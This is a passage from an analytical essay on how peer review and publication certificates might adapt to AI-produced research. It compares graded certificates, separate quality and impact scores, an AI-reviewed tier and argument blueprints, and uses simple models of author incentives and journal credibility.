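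For example, an AI system might compare studies of social media and teenage depression and report that the two are less closely linked in some cultures, which would be grade A work. If a researcher then suspected that teenagers in those cultures hide their symptoms from questionnaires because of stigma, and redirected the study to find out, the work would earn a B. The examples of grade C are historical, such as Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. It explained why people who were paid less to praise a dull task ended up liking it more, whereas psychologists of the time expected larger rewards to have larger effects.

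The grades describe the kind of thinking a paper needed, not its value. The spanning-tree proof of November 2026 would presumably get an A because a model supplied the main ideas, even though computer scientists had wanted the result for decades.

Referees can grade this way only if they know what AI systems can do. Lu and colleagues therefore want each field's editors to agree on a set of research problems, and an independent body to run the best systems on them, perhaps every three months. Journals would publish the best results in reserved slots, labelled as machine-made, and referees would compare submissions with these results. Developers would have to release their models or publish detailed specifications so that outsiders could repeat the runs.

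Because the grade depends on the work, authors have less to gain by hiding AI use, but they can still cheat. To earn a B, an author must say what they noticed and how it changed the research, because referees can't work this out from the paper. An author could therefore claim credit for an anomaly that the machine noticed. Lu and colleagues accept that some people will get away with this, but argue that the harm is limited because the result is equally sound whoever noticed the anomaly. AI companies could also cheat by keeping their best systems out of the benchmark, which would make their own papers look further beyond a machine's reach. They would have to disclose any gap between those systems and the ones tested.

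Lu and colleagues have so far tested the procedure only on two submissions they invented, which can't show whether real referees would agree on the grades. Grade C looks especially difficult, because Lu and colleagues concede that referees can recognise such ideas only after the ideas have opened a new line of research. Most referees would at first consider them poorly supported, as the Royal Society's referees did in 1845 when they turned down John Waterston's paper on the theory of gases. Lu and colleagues tell referees who hesitate between B and C to choose C, but that doesn't help an author whose paper fails the first layer.

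### Separate scores for quality and impact

The Discovery Stack is the proposal that researchers have tried. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which reviewers give a paper separate scores for quality (how rigorous and reproducible the evidence is) and impact (how far the findings advance understanding), without involving a journal.

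Reviewers first answered 13 rating questions about quality, including controls, statistics and whether the data supported the conclusions. They also commented directly on the text, and the authors could reply. The same reviewers and some new ones then answered five rating questions about impact, such as how widely the findings applied. The pilot covered 18 manuscripts in immunology and cancer biology, all available as preprints, and produced 50 quality reviews and 114 impact reviews.

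Reviewers of the same manuscript agreed more closely about quality than about impact. This held for three measures of spread, and also when the researchers randomly dropped impact reviews so that both scores came from equal numbers of people. A certificate of quality would therefore depend less on which reviewers a paper got than a certificate of impact would. The two NeurIPS committees showed a similar pattern in 2021, when they agreed least about which papers deserved special mention. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the quality scores were accurate.

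It is less clear that the reviewers were judging quality and impact separately. The two scores had a correlation of 0.73, so differences in quality accounted for about half of the variation in impact (0.73² = 0.53). Some connection is natural, since a badly supported finding is unlikely to change a field. As evidence that reviewers could separate the two, McGargill and colleagues report that ten of the 18 manuscripts fell outside a 95 per cent band around the line relating impact to quality. But that band describes the uncertainty in the line's position, not the range where individual papers should fall, so many papers would lie outside it even if the impact scores were just quality plus random noise.

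The researchers also compared the scores with the prestige of the journals the authors had submitted to. Prestige correlated significantly with impact (0.51) but not with quality (0.42). However, a sample of 16 papers is too small to show that the two correlations differ.

Of the 86 participants who completed a survey, 83 per cent preferred the process to ordinary review. However, they were volunteers, only 11 were authors, and nobody risked a rejection. About half the reviewers let authors see their names, and these reviewers gave higher impact scores than the others. Signing reports is meant to make reviewers more accountable, but it may also make them more generous, or reviewers may be more willing to sign favourable reports.

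The main practical problem is labour. Each manuscript needed about six people. Only 8.6 per cent of invited people with no connection to the project accepted, but 53 per cent did when an adviser to the project followed up personally. Ordinary journals also struggle to find reviewers. Heckner Swain (2026) gives figures in *Peer Review Triage* from Silverchair, the publishing technology company where she works. Reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 but 22.3 per cent in 2024, and an editor now sends an average of 4.5 invitations for each review. At that rate, finding six reviewers would take 27 invitations. Without a journal, somebody else would also have to find the reviewers and pay for the website.

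A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, found the study highly interesting but objected that separating quality from impact was not new. *PLOS ONE* had asked referees to ignore importance since 2006, and *eLife* already rates significance and evidence separately. The Discovery Stack adds a fixed set of questions, which makes scores comparable across papers.

### A tier for AI review

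In Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), public health researchers Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson instead propose dividing papers by who reviews them. An AI system would review simpler studies, such as systematic reviews and surveys that question people at a single point in time. A journal would label these papers as AI-reviewed or publish them in a companion journal. People would still review experiments, studies that follow participants over time, interview-based research and meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of earlier studies.

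The label would certify that an AI system had found a descriptive study sound. Patterson agreed that the AI tier would be second-class "in some ways" and said that this was intended. Universities could then reward demanding research instead of counting papers. Maddock and Patterson would reserve referees for the studies that are hardest to judge, whereas the Royal Society once reserved them for the papers that were most expensive to print.

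The journal would run its own closed AI system, and authors would have to consent to its use. People would check a random sample of the approved papers and use any errors they found to adjust the system. These audits would reveal frequent failures but could easily miss occasional ones. Suppose 4 per cent of approved papers have a serious error and the journal audits 50 papers. There is a 13 per cent chance that the sample contains no such papers (0.96⁵⁰). If an auditor notices a serious error only 30 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for referees in the *BMJ* trial, the chance of finding nothing rises to 55 per cent.

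Patterson accepts that authors could flood the AI tier with machine-made papers, but says that journals are already flooded and that the two tiers would contain the problem and protect human reviewers' time. However, single-point surveys include the formulaic studies of public health data that led PLOS and Frontiers to tighten their rules in 2025, so the AI tier would attract some of the papers that most need a sceptical reader.

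Patterson says that AI reviews have so far been comparable to human ones, and wants to test the proposed system against real human reviews. King and Worthington's own results favour AI, but they note that others have found faults in AI reviewers, including excessive leniency and failure to recognise novelty. Leniency matters more than missed novelty for a descriptive survey, which needs little novelty, because no person would normally read a paper in this tier before the journal accepted it.

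### One systematic review in three systems

Lu and colleagues describe an AI system that reviews research on diets for type 2 diabetes. It reads several hundred papers, extracts the size and results of each study, combines them into an overall estimate and writes a manuscript within hours. The three proposals would treat this manuscript differently.

| System | Who would judge it | What readers would see |
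|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Human referees, with a machine-made benchmark for comparison | Sound, grade A, machine-made |
| Discovery Stack | Two or three quality reviewers, then about six people for impact | Two scores, with no grade for AI's contribution |
| Texas A&M | AI if it is classed as a systematic review, people if it is classed as a meta-analysis | Which tier reviewed it |

The manuscript is hard to place in the Texas A&M plan. It is a systematic review, which belongs in the AI tier, but it also combines the results into an overall estimate, which makes it a meta-analysis. An author who wanted to avoid human reviewers could remove that calculation and submit the rest. Maddock and Patterson would need a rule for mixed studies, and the safest would be to send all such studies to human reviewers.

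Lu and colleagues call systematic reviews the clearest case for the reserved slots, and in one of their test cases they send a fully automated literature study there. But elsewhere they say that the slots are reserved for winners of the benchmark competition and closed to submissions, because people could submit weak machine papers to lower the standard. An author with an unsolicited machine-made review would need another way to publish it.

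None of the three certificates guarantees that anyone would catch a common mistake, which is confusing a study's standard error with its standard deviation. Studies often report one or the other. The standard deviation describes how much patients differ, and the standard error describes the uncertainty of the average. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so an AI system that mistook the standard error for the standard deviation would treat the study's average as ten times more precise than it is. Since meta-analyses weight studies by the square of their precision, this study could count 100 times too much. A human referee would have to open the original study to notice. An AI reviewer could easily extract the figures again from all several hundred studies, which is a good argument for using one here, but a similar model might misread the same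 table in the same way.

### Making authors do more of the work

The diabetes review would be much easier to check if every number were linked to the sentence or table it came from. Ma argues that authors in general should do more to help others check their work, because papers have become much easier to write than to check.

Ma's solution is a "blueprint", a map of a paper's argument that the author submits with the paper. It lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items, and records which support or contradict one another. The idea comes from mathematicians who divide a long theorem into small parts before proving it in Lean. Outside mathematics a blueprint can't prove a claim, but it shows a reader which parts of the argument to check.

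Every careful reader of an ordinary paper has to reconstruct the argument from the prose, so a blueprint saves more time in total when a paper has more such readers. If reconstruction takes two hours and a blueprint would halve that, 20 readers would save 20 hours between them, and the blueprint would be worthwhile even if it took its author ten hours to make. If only three referees ever read the paper closely, the same ten hours of work would save them three. A journal might therefore ask for blueprints only for papers that many people will rely on.

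The certificate would cover validity alone, since a clearer argument doesn't make a result new or important. Referees could check each link and spot unsupported claims more easily. But an AI system could produce the blueprint, so a paper mill might meet the requirement easily. Invented data would also fit into the map. Ma has built a prototype but does not claim that it solves these problems. The ledger kept by the 936 AI agents is better evidence that recording the sources of numbers makes them checkable, although it covered only computer experiments.

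Ma doubts that better AI reviewers would be enough, partly because dishonest authors can keep using poor systems to produce papers, and partly because a reviewer has to check each paper separately. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a machine also has to write each paper separately, and AAAI's system reviewed a whole conference's papers in less than a day. Its reviews were far from complete, but checking for faults that a machine can find in the text may soon cost as little as writing the paper. The difference in cost will probably last longest where checking a paper means repeating an experiment.

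### When polish counts for too much

A new certificate also changes what authors do to earn it. Bichler and Gopal model this by dividing an author's effort into substance (*x*), meaning the work that determines what a paper establishes, and polish (*y*), meaning its presentation. The chance that a journal endorses the paper is:

chance of endorsement = *e* × (π₀ + *s*ₓ*x* + *s*ᵧ*y*)

Here *e* is how intensively people assess each paper, π₀ is a starting value, and *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the weights that reviewers give to substance and polish. The author's effort has a cost. Leaving out differences in ability, it is:

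cost = ½(χ*x*² + 2ρ*xy* + κ*y*²)

The terms χ and κ set the costs of substance and polish, while ρ measures how much the two compete for the author's time. Authors keep adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it earned. If *A* is the reward for an extra unit of substance and *B* the reward for an extra unit of polish, this gives two equations:

- χ*x* + ρ*y* = *A*
- ρ*x* + κ*y* = *B*

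Solving them for substance gives *x* = (κ*A* − ρ*B*) ÷ (χκ − ρ²). The journal's endorsement adds to *A* in proportion to *s*ₓ and to *B* in proportion to *s*ᵧ. It therefore increases real work only if κ*s*ₓ is greater than ρ*s*ᵧ, or:

*s*ᵧ ÷ *s*ₓ < κ ÷ ρ

Compared with a platform that runs the same technical checks but has no human endorsement, a journal encourages good research only if the weight its reviewers give to polish, relative to substance, stays below a limit. When AI makes polish easier to produce, κ falls and so does the limit. A journal that used to encourage good research could then start to discourage it, even if its reviewers behaved as before.

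Reviewers may not correct this on their own. Among genuine papers, better researchers tend to produce more of both substance and polish, so polish remains a useful clue to quality. In the model, reviewers can even come to rely on it more as it gets cheaper. Bichler and Gopal give an example with ρ = 0.01:

| | κ = 0.005 | κ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the relative weight of polish | 0.50 | 0.40 |
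| Weight that reviewers actually give it | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Substance with technical checks only | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| Substance with the journal's endorsement as well | 0.862 | 0.754 |

When polish takes more effort, the journal leads authors to do more substantive work than they would without it. Once polish takes less effort, reviewers exceed the limit and authors do slightly less substantive work than they would without the journal. Bichler and Gopal chose these values to show that such a reversal is possible, and say that it requires polish to take very little effort compared with substance.

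The result also depends on polish taking time away from research. If an author can polish a paper in almost no time, ρ is close to zero, the limit becomes extremely high, and polishing displaces little research. Language models are already close to this for ordinary editing, so this part of the model may matter less than it first appears.

Data from ICLR suggest that presentation influences scores. ICLR referees rate soundness, presentation and contribution separately before giving an overall score. In 150,634 reviews, presentation had up to 41 per cent as much influence on the overall score as contribution did. This doesn't show whether ICLR is above or below the limit, because nobody has measured κ or ρ and because a high presentation score may reward useful clarity.

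A journal could give less weight to polish by asking referees to state a paper's contribution, importance and evidence before they recommend a decision. Polish is a useful clue to a paper's quality, so the journal would judge some papers less accurately without it, though the loss is small if referees read carefully.

### The genuine share of accepted papers

Cheap papers can damage a certificate even if honest authors don't change what they do. Bichler and Gopal define credibility as the share of endorsed papers that are genuine contributions. If a journal receives *N* genuine papers and *Z* worthless ones, and accepts them at rates *a* and *b*:

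credibility = *aN* ÷ (*aN* + *bZ*)

Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 genuine papers and accepts 30 per cent of them. The table shows what happens as worthless submissions increase.

| Genuine papers received | Worthless papers received | Worthless papers accepted | Genuine papers accepted | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% = 50 | 300 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5% = 250 | 300 | 55% |
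| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1% = 50 | 300 | 86% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5% = 250 | 150 | 38% |

In the second row, the referees still reject 95 per cent of worthless papers, but almost half of what the journal publishes is now worthless. To restore its credibility, the journal would have to let through only a fifth as many worthless papers, as in the third row.

The last row shows what happens if half of the genuine authors then leave because the certificate is worth less to them. Credibility falls again, which gives the others a reason to leave. In one of Bichler and Gopal's simulations, worthless papers slow down review and referees accept them as readily as genuine ones. When there are few worthless papers, 97 per cent of genuine authors submit. As the number of worthless papers rises, this share falls gradually to about 29 per cent, and then a small further increase reduces it to zero. Removing some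 of the worthless papers does not then bring the authors back, because no one wants to be the first to return to a journal that nobody trusts. The model does not predict that real journals will reach this point, but it suggests that an editor should watch how many good authors still submit, since the average quality of those who remain can rise while the journal is losing authors.

A filter's benefit also depends on which kind of worthless paper the journal receives. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 worthless papers contain errors and 4,000 are correct but trivial. A validity check that catches 80 per cent of the faulty papers leaves 4,200 worthless ones. If the journal accepts 5 per cent of those, it publishes 210, and credibility is 59 per cent. A filter that catches 80 per cent of the trivial papers instead leaves 1,800, of which the journal publishes 90, and credibility is 77 per cent.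 Better error-checking therefore does little for a journal that mainly receives correct but trivial papers, and AI reviewers have been weakest at judging importance. The calculation also assumes that the filter never rejects a good paper. If it rejected a large share of them, the journal would lose much of the benefit.

A certificate for validity alone avoids part of this problem, because a correct but trivial paper deserves it. The Discovery Stack's quality score and the first layer of Lu and colleagues' system would both remain accurate if thousands of such papers arrived, but readers would still need another way to decide what to read.

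### Grades that go out of date

Any grade that compares a paper with current AI systems will lose its meaning as the systems improve. A grade of B given in 2026 might describe work that a free program could do in 2028. Lu and colleagues therefore propose that each grade should be dated and record what the work required at the time. Journals would keep the old benchmarks and not regrade old papers. If machines eventually matched every kind of human contribution, the grades would merge into one.

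Dating the grades answers the basic objection, but they could still be wrong on the day they are issued. A year-old benchmark makes too many papers look beyond a machine's reach. Quarterly updates would reduce this error but not eliminate it. Private models are harder to account for. The unit distance result of May 2026 came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so a benchmark of public systems might have suggested that no machine could have found the result.

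Disputes over old grades would also be hard to settle. Lu and colleagues would let a challenger run the best available system on the literature that existed when the author submitted the paper, and see whether it produces the same work. But a newer model may have been trained on the disputed paper, and a company may have withdrawn the older one. The archived benchmark results avoid both problems, though they cover only the questions editors chose to include.

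### Rewarding what is easy to check

Machines are better at checking a calculation than at judging a historian's interpretation of an archive. If certificates depend on machine checks, researchers may move towards questions that machines can check. Lu and colleagues share this worry, and think money, doctoral students and prestige could gather around such questions even if nobody intends it. They would delay grade C in fields that rarely use AI, because few referees there could judge what AI can do. The delay would prevent some bad grades, but wouldn't help a historian who competes for the same grant as someone with a grade C paper.

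The Discovery Stack and the Texas A&M plan both offer a partial answer by leaving harder judgments to people. A funder could also reserve money for slow research that no machine can check. Lu and colleagues say such support has to come from institutions because a certificate can't provide it.

### Whether hiring committees would care

A certificate helps an author only if hiring and grant committees take it into account. The company that runs Web of Science reduced *eLife*'s detailed ratings to something close to accepted or rejected, which is a discouraging precedent. Committees with 200 applications to read may simplify any new certificate in the same way, or keep relying on journal names.

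Lu and colleagues think universal adoption of the grades is unnecessary as long as prize, fellowship and hiring committees treat a grade C as a good sign. A funding agency could start by asking reviewers whether a proposed project goes beyond what AI could do. This would give researchers a reason to care about the distinction before any journal adopted the grades. The plan is reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

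Committees might instead take the labels too seriously. Lu and colleagues insist that an A grade describes a paper without demoting it, but few candidates would want many A grades on their CVs. Lu and colleagues also expect that much doctoral research in fields such as data science could receive an A, including careful studies that other researchers need. Maddock and Patterson accept a loss of status for the AI tier because they want to discourage people from publishing many simple papers. Lu and colleagues do not want that effect, but their system could easily have it.

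### Who would pay

Lu and colleagues say that their system needs no new institutions, but it needs a body to run the benchmarks and a permanent archive of the results. They suggest that scientific societies, publishers or funders pay for these jointly. A journal could start for almost nothing by adding a question to its review form asking whether an AI system could have produced the paper. A conference could try the reserved slots for one year.

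The biochemists' preprint exchange ended when the NIH closed it, which shows the risk of depending on one funder. AAAI-26 showed that machine checks are now cheap, so certifiers would mostly need money for human reviewers, audits and staff to handle complaints.

They could charge authors a fixed fee for each assessment. This would avoid Hindawi's incentive to approve papers, but some authors could not afford it. An archive of old benchmarks has no obvious customers, so it would probably need a long-term grant.
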